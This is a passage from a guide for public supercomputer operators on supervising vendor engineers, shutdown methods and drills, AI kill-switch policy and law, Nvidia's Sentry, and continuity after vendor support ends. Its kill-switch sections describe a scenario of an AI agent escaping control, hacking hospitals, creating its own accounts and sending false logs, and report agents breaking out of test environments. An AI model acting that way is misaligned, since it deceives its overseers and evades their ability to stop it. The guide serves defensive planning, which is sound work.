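### Supervising the vendor's engineers

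An engineer with administrator rights can skip all these checks in a few minutes, so remote sessions and site visits need rules of their own:

- Give access to one named engineer, for one task and a fixed number of hours. Shared accounts make it impossible to tell who did what.
- Route remote sessions through a computer that the operator controls. It should record every command and keep the record where the vendor can't change it.
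- Have a member of staff watch, with the authority and the means to cut the connection.
- Put any code the engineer brings through the normal update procedure, even a small change to a script.
- Check files before they leave. A memory dump that the vendor wants for diagnosis can contain users' data.
- Close the account afterwards, change any passwords the engineer used, and compare software and firmware versions with those from before the session.

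These rules take staff time. A centre with two administrators can't watch a session that lasts all night, but it can record the session and review it the next morning. It can do the same in an emergency where the machine is already down and only the vendor can repair it.

The person watching often won't understand every command, but they can insist that the engineer stop and explain before deleting, overwriting or restarting anything. At Kyoto, someone could have used that pause to ask whether the old script was still running.

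## Make sure the operator can shut the machine down, and know who else can

Files at Kyoto kept disappearing for 43 hours. An operator that notices a problem like that has to stop the work quickly, using either a narrow measure or a broad one. Cancelling a job affects one user, but it relies on software that an intruder may have altered. Cutting the power doesn't rely on that software, but it also interrupts hundreds of users who did nothing wrong.

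### Five ways to stop work

The times below are typical for a well-run centre. Each operator should replace them with its own measurements.

| Method | Who can do it | Time | What users lose | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a job | The user or an administrator | About a minute | Work since the job last saved its state | The job's servers have none of its processes left, and their GPUs are idle |
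| Close accounts | An administrator, or whoever runs the access platform | Minutes | Access; running jobs carry on | New logins fail, and no old session is still open |
| Isolate the network | The host's network staff | Minutes | Jobs that need outside data; the rest carry on | A web request from inside times out on every outside link |
| Power off servers through their management controllers | Anyone with the controllers' passwords | Seconds for one server, minutes for thousands | Everything in memory | The racks' own power meters drop |
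| Cut facility power | Whoever can reach the breakers and the backup supply | Seconds, once someone is there | Everything in memory, and perhaps files the machine was writing | Meters on the grid, battery and generator sides all read zero |

Slurm, the scheduler on JUPITER, cancels a job by sending its programs a signal to stop. By default, it kills them 30 seconds later if they are still running. A program that is waiting for a faulty disk or GPU can remain after that, so staff should check the servers as well as the queue. They should also block new jobs from the user, because a script may resubmit the cancelled one.

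Closing an account doesn't stop the user's running jobs or end their open sessions. On Linux, locking a user's password doesn't disable their SSH keys, which are files that let them log in without a password. Administrators therefore have to remove the keys, end the sessions and cancel the jobs separately.

Isolating the network disrupts honest users little, because the servers can still exchange data with each other. But it's easy to make mistakes. A machine may have separate links for large data transfers and for the vendor's support engineers, and blocking the main connection leaves both open. Staff who work from home may also lock themselves out, so they need a protected route to the management controllers that stays open during the isolation.

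If the operator suspects that someone is stealing data or a model, it should first isolate the machine from the network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying that out takes 80 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second and about 13 minutes over one of 10 gigabits per second, and a meeting to discuss whether to act could easily take longer.

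None of these methods stops a copy of a model that has already left the machine. Users routinely download their models, and backups may hold more copies. After a shutdown, the operator should search its transfer logs for large outgoing files and contact the sites that received them, though it can't make those sites delete anything.

Powering off a server wipes its memory, so running jobs lose any work since their last save. If jobs save at regular intervals, a sudden stop loses an average of half an interval of work per server. For a centre with a hundred servers and hourly saves, that is 50 server-hours. A job that has run on all hundred servers for 20 hours without saving loses 2,000 server-hours. When there is time, staff should tell jobs to save first and let each operating system shut down normally.

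The last method needs a planned shutdown order. The GPU servers shut down first, then storage, once it has finished writing, and then the network. The cooling pumps stop last because hot chips still need water for a while. In a fire or a serious leak, nobody should wait for these steps.

Restarting the machine can be harder than shutting it down, and may require the vendor. Old disks and power supplies often fail when they cool down and warm up again, so the centre needs spares. Firmware that staff installed earlier but never activated will take effect when the servers restart, even if nobody meant to update them then. Virtual machines that returned their Nvidia licences need new ones within 20 minutes of restarting. JUPITER might need Eviden to fix a fault in the cooling controls.

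### The shutdowns of May 2020

Operators have shut down large public machines at short notice. In May 2020 intruders entered supercomputers in several European countries, using login details stolen from users. On 11 May the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed it to users. Universities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg took five systems out of service the same day. Jülich, which now hosts JUPITER, and centres in Dresden and near Munich followed later that week. The Swiss national centre also closed its machines to outside access.

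ARCHER's staff blocked logins and new jobs but let running and queued jobs continue. The machine reopened to users on 22 May, after eleven days. It had 4,920 nodes, so stopping it completely for that long would have lost about 1.3 million node hours. The actual loss was smaller because some jobs kept running at first.

During the recovery, ARCHER's operators cancelled every existing password and SSH key, so each user had to set up access again. They investigated with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Cray, the machine's maker, which HPE had bought the year before. The operators could close the machine on their own authority, but they wanted the vendor's help before reopening it.

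These intruders wanted access to the machines and did not try to prevent the shutdowns. The episode is good evidence that European centres can act within hours, but an owner can learn little from it about a case where someone else controls the management controllers.

### When the off switch is the way in

CVE-2024-54085, the MegaRAC flaw that let attackers bypass a management controller's login, is one such case. Eclypsium, which found it, warned that an attacker could make a server restart endlessly with the owner unable to stop it, or damage its firmware so that it never started again. An intruder can therefore use the same tool that lets an operator switch off a thousand servers from home to switch them off, or to keep the operator from doing so.

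The operator needs a second way to cut the power that doesn't pass through the controllers. Many racks have power strips with remote switches, but these help only if they use a different network and different passwords from the controllers. Otherwise somebody has to switch off the breaker by hand, so it needs a clear label.

Confirming a shutdown also shouldn't depend on the server's controller, because an intruder who has taken it over can make it report that the server is off when it isn't. The power meter in the rack is a separate device, and a busy GPU server draws several kilowatts, so it is hard to hide one that is still working.

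Operators can also limit how many servers one person may power off at once. Requiring a second administrator to approve shutting down more than, say, fifty would limit the damage from sabotage and typing errors, but it would also delay a real emergency stop. A reasonable compromise is to keep a password for full shutdown in a sealed envelope on site and treat a broken seal as an incident.

### Who holds each switch

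Policymakers have recently taken up the same subject under the name "AI kill switch", mostly with commercial AI companies in mind. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" that range from hardware and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown but may neither own the technology nor have developed it. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, someone can block a single address or disconnect many at the network level, and disconnect one chip or an entire data centre at the infrastructure level.

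Feldgoise and colleagues (CSET) would ask four questions before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. For an incident in one building, the register of a machine's parties already contains many of the answers, if it includes telephone numbers. The questions are more useful for incidents that spread. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

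*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about failure. It gives a six-rung ladder for an AI system that has escaped its operators' control in the United States. The last column below applies the ladder to JUPITER, by inference from the public documents.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail | At JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
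| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the AI | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | The project's own staff, and Jülich |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about | Jülich |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | The project's own staff, or Jülich by cancelling the job |
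| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Jülich |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, the data centre's landlord | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | Jülich's internet provider |
| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad | The local electricity company |

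Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. A mid-sized firm builds the agent on a model licensed from a developer and runs it in rented space. The developer has no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into hospitals and utilities, creates new accounts for itself and sends the firm false logs.

A public machine has one advantage, which is that Jülich can act on the second, third and fourth rungs alone, while the companies in the example would have to find and persuade each other. But that makes Jülich a single point of failure. If its duty officer doesn't answer or its administrators' accounts have been compromised, all three rungs fail at once. False logs would be just as much of a problem there, so the host should monitor things that a user's program can't edit, such as power draw and traffic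 at the firewall.

The paper also warns that people may take too long to agree that a system is out of control. An operator can prepare by writing down what the duty officer may do without asking, such as closing all logins after a confirmed break-in. Cutting power to the whole machine could require a second named person, with a deputy for each.

### Why cutting the grid connection is slow

People who imagine a government pulling the plug usually have the sixth rung in mind. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could legally do this quickly. If companies won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that electricity rules have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. By the time a judge signed an order, the agent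 might have copied itself elsewhere.

Officials would first have to find the site hosting the model. Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, so many more sites could host one, and small sites are harder to notice.

A data centre may stay on after it loses its grid connection. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running. Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, has had at least three large transfers to backup power since 2024.

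The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces the transfer on 10 July 2024 to a failed part on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

Data centres keep running through such dips on an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries that takes over at once and lasts until a diesel generator starts. Many are also set to switch to backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay on it until somebody switches them back by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid that evening, and about 1,260 of it left at the third dip and did not return for hours.

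The largest transfer came on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern US, reports that a mechanical failure took out another line at 7:56 in the morning. Data centres moved 2,970 megawatts to backup power, which raised the grid's voltage and caused a second group of data centres to switch. In all, about 3,800 megawatts switched without warning, about 240 times what JUPITER drew in its benchmark run. PJM brought the balance of supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes.

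No official was trying to stop a computer in either case. But if a utility disconnected a site, the same batteries and generators would presumably start, and the operator would have to switch them off too. The voltage swings also give a utility good reason to refuse to disconnect a very large customer suddenly.

US authorities can already move data centres off the grid in one situation. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that lets an electricity distributor direct large customers to use their backup supplies, which frees power for everyone else and leaves the computers running.

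The white paper covers American law, so a European ministry would have to check its own. It also concedes that cutting off the electricity is unlikely to stop a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. A public owner would therefore do better to give the host control over shutting down the machine than to rely on the utility.

The register should list backup power supplies separately. Supercomputer centres often back up only storage, networks and cooling, because batteries and generators for every GPU would be expensive. Opening the grid breaker at such a centre would stop the GPUs but leave the login servers and users' files online. Staff should know which circuits have batteries, where the generators' stop buttons are, and how soon the utility will let the machine draw full power again.

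### Nvidia's Sentry

Vendors are also building shutdown tools into new machines. Nvidia (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. The platform's first layer is OpenShell, open-source software that limits each agent to the files, tools and networks listed in a policy. The second is Sentry, which runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor on the server's network card.

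In Nvidia's design, the agent runs on one processor and the AI model that does its reasoning runs elsewhere. BlueField-4 sits on the only path between them. According to Nvidia, Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic, checks each request against rules and reads the memory the agent runs in. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds. The agent can't switch Sentry off, even if it has taken over the server's operating system, because Sentry doesn't rely on that system.

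*Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) calls this a safety net, not a universal "off switch". Sentry enforces boundaries set in advance, so it doesn't stop harm that stays within them. It would also do little about an ordinary simulation or a training run, which has no separate model to consult. JUPITER uses an older generation of hardware and wasn't built to this design, but machines that public bodies order now could be.

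For an owner, it matters most who sets the rules and who can override them. One of the platform's stated principles is that AI labs, the organisations using agents and hardware providers share responsibility. That is sensible as a general idea, but in an emergency somebody has to have the last word. Before switching Sentry on, a public operator should get written answers to a few questions:

- Who writes the rules, and whose signature does the network card require before it accepts new ones?
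- Can Nvidia, or a security company connected to the system, change a rule or stop an agent from outside?
- If the card fails, does traffic stop or pass unchecked?
- Can the host's staff bypass a wrong rule at night without calling anyone?
- Who can read the decrypted traffic, which may include users' confidential questions and data?

If only the host can change the rules, Sentry gives the host another way to stop work. If Nvidia can change them remotely, Nvidia belongs in the "stop" column. Sentry is a feature that the owner chooses to install. Auditors would need to check whether accelerators contain a similar hidden feature.

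After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Automatic shutdown avoids the delay while people confer, but on a shared public machine a false alarm could destroy weeks of other people's work. An automatic rule should therefore start by stopping the suspect job or cutting its network access, and people should decide whether to cut the machine's power.

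### Kill-switch laws

*Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a system. Congress has had both House and Senate proposals before it, and Feldgoise and colleagues still described them as proposals in mid-November.

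California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that needs no vote by the state legislature. Its stated aim is to "advance the creation" of a kill switch, so it doesn't give officials one they can use now.

Few projects on a public machine would reach the federal bill's threshold. ParTec's estimate of €500 million over six years is about €83 million a year for all of JUPITER, or $100 million at $1.20 to the euro, so a project would need the entire machine for about a year to reach it. A finished model that cost more than the threshold to develop could still run there. The US government can't give orders to Jülich, but it could presumably order an American developer to withdraw a model that Jülich's users depend on.

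The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, hosts an article supporting such a law. The article cites a statement by more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies, who asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. The MegaRAC flaw partly supports this worry, because a switch that officials can reach remotely is also a target for attackers. That risk is a reason to keep the switch local and test it, but only a weak reason not to have one.

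Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A technician with a minister's signed order still needs to know which breaker to open and whether the generator will start when it opens.

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The headline reason in Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is that a British switch would do nothing about "super intelligences created in the US". This is a fair objection to a national switch as protection against the world's most powerful AI, but it doesn't apply to the operators of Isambard-AI in Bristol, who need to be able to stop their machine because of intruders, leaks and bad updates.

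### A shutdown drill

An operator can practise shutdowns on one rack every few months and on the whole machine once a year, at the start of planned maintenance. The vendor's remote connections should be off and its engineers out of the room. Whoever is on duty should be in charge, not the centre's best administrator. For the first test, a staff member uses a test account to start a harmless program that ignores requests to stop.

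The limits below are starting points. A large centre may need longer for some steps and should decide how long before the drill.

| Step | Pass if |
|---|---|
| Call the duty officer outside office hours | They answer within 15 minutes and can order a stop without further permission |
| Cancel the test job | Within 2 minutes no process remains and the GPUs are idle |
| Close the test account | Within 10 minutes its open session has ended, its SSH key fails and the scheduler refuses its jobs |
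| Isolate the network | Within 10 minutes web requests time out on every outside link, and staff can still reach the management controllers |
| Power off the rack through the controllers | Within 10 minutes every server is off, according to the rack's meter |
| Unplug one controller's network cable and stop that server another way | Staff find the right switch or breaker within 15 minutes and affect no other rack |
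| Cut the rack's grid supply, then its batteries and generators | All the meters read zero, and cooling for the rest of the machine continues |
| Restart without the vendor | By the next day at least 95 per cent of servers run jobs, sample files match their earlier checksums and firmware versions haven't changed |

A checksum is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file does. The version check detects firmware that was waiting for a restart to take effect.

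Someone who isn't taking part in the drill should record the times and note every password, key or telephone number that staff had to look for. A step that works only after a call to a vendor counts as a failure, even if the vendor answers at once. If the call was needed to stop something, the vendor's name goes in the "stop" column. If it was needed to restart something, the operator should find out which part, password or file was missing and try to have it on site before the next drill.

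## Prepare for the loss of vendor support

The shutdown drill checks whether a centre can restart its machine without the vendor. Vendor withdrawal, meaning the end of updates, parts, licences or staff support, can last for the rest of the machine's life. A government may order it, or the vendor may drop the product or run out of money. The warning owners get ranges from a few hours to more than a year.

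### Tianhe-2 and the Russian machines

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, led the TOP500 from June 2013 until June 2016. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built it with 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. NUDT planned to upgrade it in 2015 with the next Xeon Phi, but the US government refused Intel an export licence. In February 2015 the Commerce Department also put NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling them American technology. The department said it believed NUDT's machines supported work on nuclear explosives.

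The refusal didn't affect the chips already in Guangzhou, so Tianhe-2 kept running at its old speed. NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace the Xeon Phi. The upgraded machine entered the TOP500 in June 2018 at 61 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second), up from 34. Even with its own chip designers, NUDT completed the upgrade about three years late, and the machine still ran on its original Intel processors.

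Russian operators lost far more after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Intel, AMD and Nvidia stopped sales in March, and Nvidia closed its Russian office that October. Dell and HPE left during the year, which ended official repairs, so owners had to rely on independent workshops and whatever parts they could find. Red Hat stopped selling and supporting its version of Linux in Russia, and customers with time-limited licences from departing vendors had no official way to renew them.

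In December 2022 Intel's website stopped providing drivers to Russian users. The downloads were working again early in 2023, and Intel said that access to them was part of its warranty obligations. The interruption would have had little effect on an owner that had kept its own copies.

The machines already in Russia kept running after sales stopped. Sberbank and Yandex, which both had large clusters of Nvidia GPUs, launched new language models in spring 2023, more than a year later. Some new hardware also reached Russia, but a public owner that obeys the law can't plan on such shipments. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months.

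No public evidence shows Intel or Nvidia disabling installed chips in either country, although Washington had strong reason to want this in Russia. This makes remote disablement look less likely, but it doesn't prove that newer chips can't be disabled remotely. The well-documented damage came from withholding supplies.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Fortune (2026). To ensure compliance, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends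 foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic could comply within hours because it runs these models on computers it controls, and customers have no copy to keep running. If Nvidia received a similar order, it would have to stop shipments, downloads and support, but the accelerators in Jülich would go on working. The directive is therefore weak evidence about installed hardware. It matters more to research groups that use a hosted model in their work on a public machine. Those groups should know which open model they could run locally instead.

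In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Reiners (2026) argues that the episode made Europeans more afraid of American coercion than they need to be. Reiners describes the order as a hasty reaction to an alleged "jailbreak", a way past a model's safety limits, and says export controls were the only tool available. Reiners also argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to turn customers away.

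Reiners also gives the best reply. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026, the EU's senior digital official asked above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models. The EU did not get even an informal guarantee, and the US has since tightened its controls on the most advanced models.

The argument is persuasive about motives, because cutting off customers drives them to other suppliers, as happened with Tianhe-2. But an operator has to plan for an order's effects, whatever its motive. Although nobody meant the June directive as coercion, it stood for 18 days and cut off American customers as well.

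### An American rule about who may use the chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts some of this remote access and applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

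Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to certain foreign organisations. These are organisations that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12,000,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

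An Nvidia Hopper chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

That is about 14 per cent of Isambard-AI. A small allocation to a Chinese research partner would stay well below it, but a European subsidiary of a Chinese company could exceed it with one large training run.

Three details matter to a public host:

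- The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. If a machine starts to provide such access later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer to get a licence.
- "Linked" data centres count as one if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. EuroHPC's common access portal alone may not meet that description, but a system that moved jobs and data freely between its machines might.
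- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule covers related software and technology as well as chips, so a host that admits the wrong customer could lose replacement parts and perhaps updates. Before approving a very large allocation, the host should record where the user's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Owners who find the rule unclear can send comments to the bureau until 19 January 2027.

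### What Intel's decision meant for Dawn

Vendors retire products every year, though export controls get more attention. The partners behind Dawn, an AI supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, announced it in November 2023. It had 1,024 Intel Max 1550 accelerators in 256 Dell servers, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Intel had launched the Max line at the start of that year, about two years late. CRN's *Intel To Sunset First-Gen Max Series GPU* reports that by 2024 Intel was winding the line down to focus on two other products, Gaudi and Falcon Shores. In January 2025 Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores either, so Max owners lost the obvious successor.

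Intel lists January 2026 as the expected end of the Max 1100, a smaller model in the same line, and gives it a three-year warranty. On the same terms, the warranty on accelerators installed in Dawn in late 2023 would run out in late 2026. WhatPSU's *Intel Begins Deprecation of Ponte Vecchio and Arctic Sound Data Center GPUs* reports that Intel also deprecated support for the Max line in version 1.3.3 of XPU Manager, its tool for monitoring these GPUs, and advised owners to stay on version 1.2.42. An old monitoring tool can work for years, but its remaining faults will probably not be fixed.

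In early 2026 the British government announced £36 million for a new machine at Cambridge. Techzine's *DAWN supercomputer gets upgrade and swaps Intel for AMD* reports that AMD's MI355X accelerators replace Dawn's Intel chips. The companies cited in National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* say that Zenith, the new machine, has six times Dawn's performance.

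Techzine presents Cambridge's switch as a deliberate widening of Britain's range of suppliers, and the reports don't say that Intel's decision forced it. Dawn would have needed a replacement eventually, and the end of the Max line probably made a second Intel machine unattractive.

The switch was easier because much else stayed the same. Dell built the servers for both machines, and StackHPC, a small British company that had worked on Dawn, supplied the new software, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Users still have to rebuild programs written with Intel's own tools so that they work with AMD's ROCm software. AI programs written in PyTorch, a widely used framework that supports both companies' chips, usually need less work.

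An owner of a discontinued product should also find out who else has it. Aurora, a US Energy Department supercomputer, has more than 60,000 of Intel's Max GPUs, and Intel is unlikely to neglect a customer of that size. Owners with fewer of these GPUs may benefit from fixes Intel makes for Aurora, and could agree to swap spare parts with each other.

### Atos's debts and the French state

Eviden, JUPITER's main supplier, was in trouble while it was still building the machine. By March 2024 its parent company, Atos, had more than €4.5 billion of debt, according to insideHPC's *Eviden Caught up in Atos’ Financial, Acquisition Struggles* (2024). Atos's shares had fallen from about €100 in 2017 to €2.08. Airbus had abandoned a plan to buy nearly 30 per cent of Eviden, and the sale of another Atos division had just failed.

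Emmanuel Le Roux, who ran Eviden's supercomputer business, said the debt had no effect on daily operations. In insideHPC's *Eviden* (2024), he said the business was hiring and its sales had grown 15 per cent in 2023. He also relied on a French government promise of 19 March to protect Atos's strategic activities, and was repeating it to customers "every hour".

The government kept its promise, but it took two years:

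| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The government promised a "national solution" |
| December 2024 | Atos completed its financial restructuring, according to Atos (2025) |
| June 2025 | The state made an offer worth up to €410 million, according to Atos (2025) |
| July 2025 | The two sides signed a purchase agreement |
| 31 March 2026 | The state completed the purchase for up to €404 million |

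The business now trades as Bull, and the French state owns all of it. The final price includes €104 million in payments that depend on conditions after the sale (Atos, 2026). The price fell slightly because a data consultancy dropped out of the deal.

Le Roux's assurance held up, since the supplier delivered JUPITER during the crisis. But for much of that time EuroHPC couldn't know who would own the company that had to maintain its machine, and no ordinary customer could have arranged the rescue. France had particular reasons to act, because Bull has more than 3,000 staff, works for the defence industry and runs what it describes as Europe's only supercomputer factory (Bull, 2026). A small software supplier in the same position might close.

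The register of JUPITER's suppliers should now name Bull and its new owner in the entries for servers and cooling, because "Eviden" remains an Atos brand for cybersecurity and other products. The state bought shares in the company, which normally leaves existing contracts in place, so Bull GmbH should still owe EuroHPC the same maintenance. Atos, the seller, says in a press release that the deal ensures "full continuity of service", but EuroHPC should ask Bull to confirm the support dates and contacts in writing.

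State ownership makes a vendor's insolvency less likely but does little to reduce dependence on chip suppliers. In August 2026 Bull won a €388 million contract for a EuroHPC machine in Finland, which will use AMD accelerators and is due for delivery in 2027 (Rahmoune, 2026, *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros*). The contract reduces EuroHPC's dependence on Nvidia but increases its dependence on Bull.

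### How long 400 spares last

Suppose support ends for a centre with 4,000 working accelerators and 400 spares. While the centre replaces every failure, the stock lasts for:

years = spares ÷ (accelerators × yearly failure rate)

The best-known public data on failures in a large fleet come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained a language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed 148 of those stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. The yearly rate is therefore:

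(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

At 9 per cent, the centre loses 360 accelerators in a year, and its 400 spares last about 13 months.

However, these figures count interruptions to a job, not permanent GPU failures. All the GPUs in such a job work in step, so one error can stop the whole job, and the GPU may be fine after a restart. Modern GPUs can also replace a damaged part of their memory with a reserve part. Meta's count doesn't show how many GPUs needed replacing, so 9 per cent is a cautious planning figure. The lower rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the rate.

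| Permanent failures per year | How long 400 spares last | Accelerators still working after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 4,000 |
| 3% | 3 years 4 months | About 3,800 |
| 9% | 13 months | About 2,770 |

Even in the worst row, more than two-thirds of the machine's accelerators still work after five years. A centre should replace these failure rates with its own once it has a year of repair records, counting only accelerators that never returned to service.

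The formula assumes steady, independent failures. Chance would move the 13-month date by only about a month either way, but a manufacturing defect could move it much further. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, needed three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. A centre without vendor support would have to get through a similar period using only its own stock of spares.

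Spares also run out faster if staff can't replace individual chips. If four accelerators share a board and the centre can only swap whole boards, 400 spare accelerators provide only 100 replacements. At a 9 per cent failure rate, those last little more than three months, unless a workshop can salvage the good chips from failed boards. Cheaper parts can run out first. A machine with plenty of GPUs still stops if nobody can replace a cooling pump or storage controller.

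### Working chips without security fixes

After vendor support ends, a machine loses capacity slowly, and staff can measure the decline. Its security stays the same at first but can worsen in a day when somebody finds a serious flaw that only the vendor can fix.

| What ends | Effect on capacity | Effect on security | What the centre can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement accelerators | Falls once the spares run out | Little | Take parts from failed servers |
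| Accelerator firmware and closed drivers | None at first; new Linux versions may stop working later | New flaws stay open | Switch off affected features, restrict users, repair the open kernel driver |
| Management controller firmware | Usually none | New flaws stay open | Isolate the management network |
| Linux subscription | None at first | Flaws stay open until the centre switches supplier | Move to another version of Linux |
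| The vendor's engineers | One difficult fault can stop the machine | Slower recovery from an attack | Use trained staff or an independent company |

If no fix is coming for a GPU driver flaw that any logged-in user can exploit, the centre can give each project its own servers and wipe them between projects, or admit only users it knows well. In the worst case it may have to reserve the machine for its own staff, which would end public access even though all 4,000 accelerators still worked.

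Spare parts can't solve this problem, so an owner needs separate targets for how long the machine should keep most of its capacity and how long it can safely admit outside users. The second period may be much shorter. Sensitive work such as medical research should move elsewhere first, while work on public climate data could stay.

### A continuity plan

A plan needs agreed signals for action, because the best moment to act is usually before support ends.

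| Signal | What to do |
|---|---|
| The vendor announces an end-of-sale date | Order the remaining spares before the last order date, and ask when security fixes end |
| The vendor's parent can't refinance its debts or find a buyer | Download everything the contract allows, and check who would take over maintenance |
| A government proposes new export controls or sanctions | Bring forward lawful deliveries and repairs, and get legal advice |
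| Support stops | Freeze software versions, close the vendor's remote access and start rationing spares |

The cheapest preparation is to keep local mirrors, which are complete copies of outside download sites. The centre already keeps firmware and driver releases, and it should also store its Linux packages, AMD's or Nvidia's libraries, users' common containers, licence files and repair manuals. Open-source programs also depend on package collections, and *Open Source*, from the European computing research network HiPEAC, notes that companies and foundations host nearly all the important ones in the United States. Installed programs would keep running if these collections became inaccessible, so the paper's warning that European software would stop working is too strong, but staff could struggle to build new versions or repair old ones.

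HiPEAC wants publicly funded European mirrors, which would save each centre from copying everything itself. Until they exist, a centre can mirror the packages its users install and try the copies during its disconnection test. A mirror preserves existing fixes but can't supply new ones. For open-source code, a group of centres could write their own fixes and maintain a separate version. They can't do this for signed firmware without a valid signature, even if they have the source code from an escrow deposit.

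The number of spares should depend on how long the centre wants to run without the vendor, and at what capacity. To run 4,000 accelerators at full strength for two years, a centre needs 720 spares at the 9 per cent annual rate, or 240 at 3 per cent. Buying 720 would add 18 per cent to the number of accelerators, and it would be reasonable for many owners to buy fewer and accept a smaller machine in the second year. Spares also need a short test every few months, with the firmware that the rest of the machine runs, because a board stored since delivery may not work when it is needed.

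Trained staff take longer to get than spare parts. At least two people should be able to do each essential job, including replacing an accelerator board, rebuilding the management system, repairing the network and restarting the cooling. They can learn by doing routine repairs while the vendor's engineers watch. When one of them leaves, the centre should train a replacement, because a small centre can lose half its knowledge of a system with one resignation.

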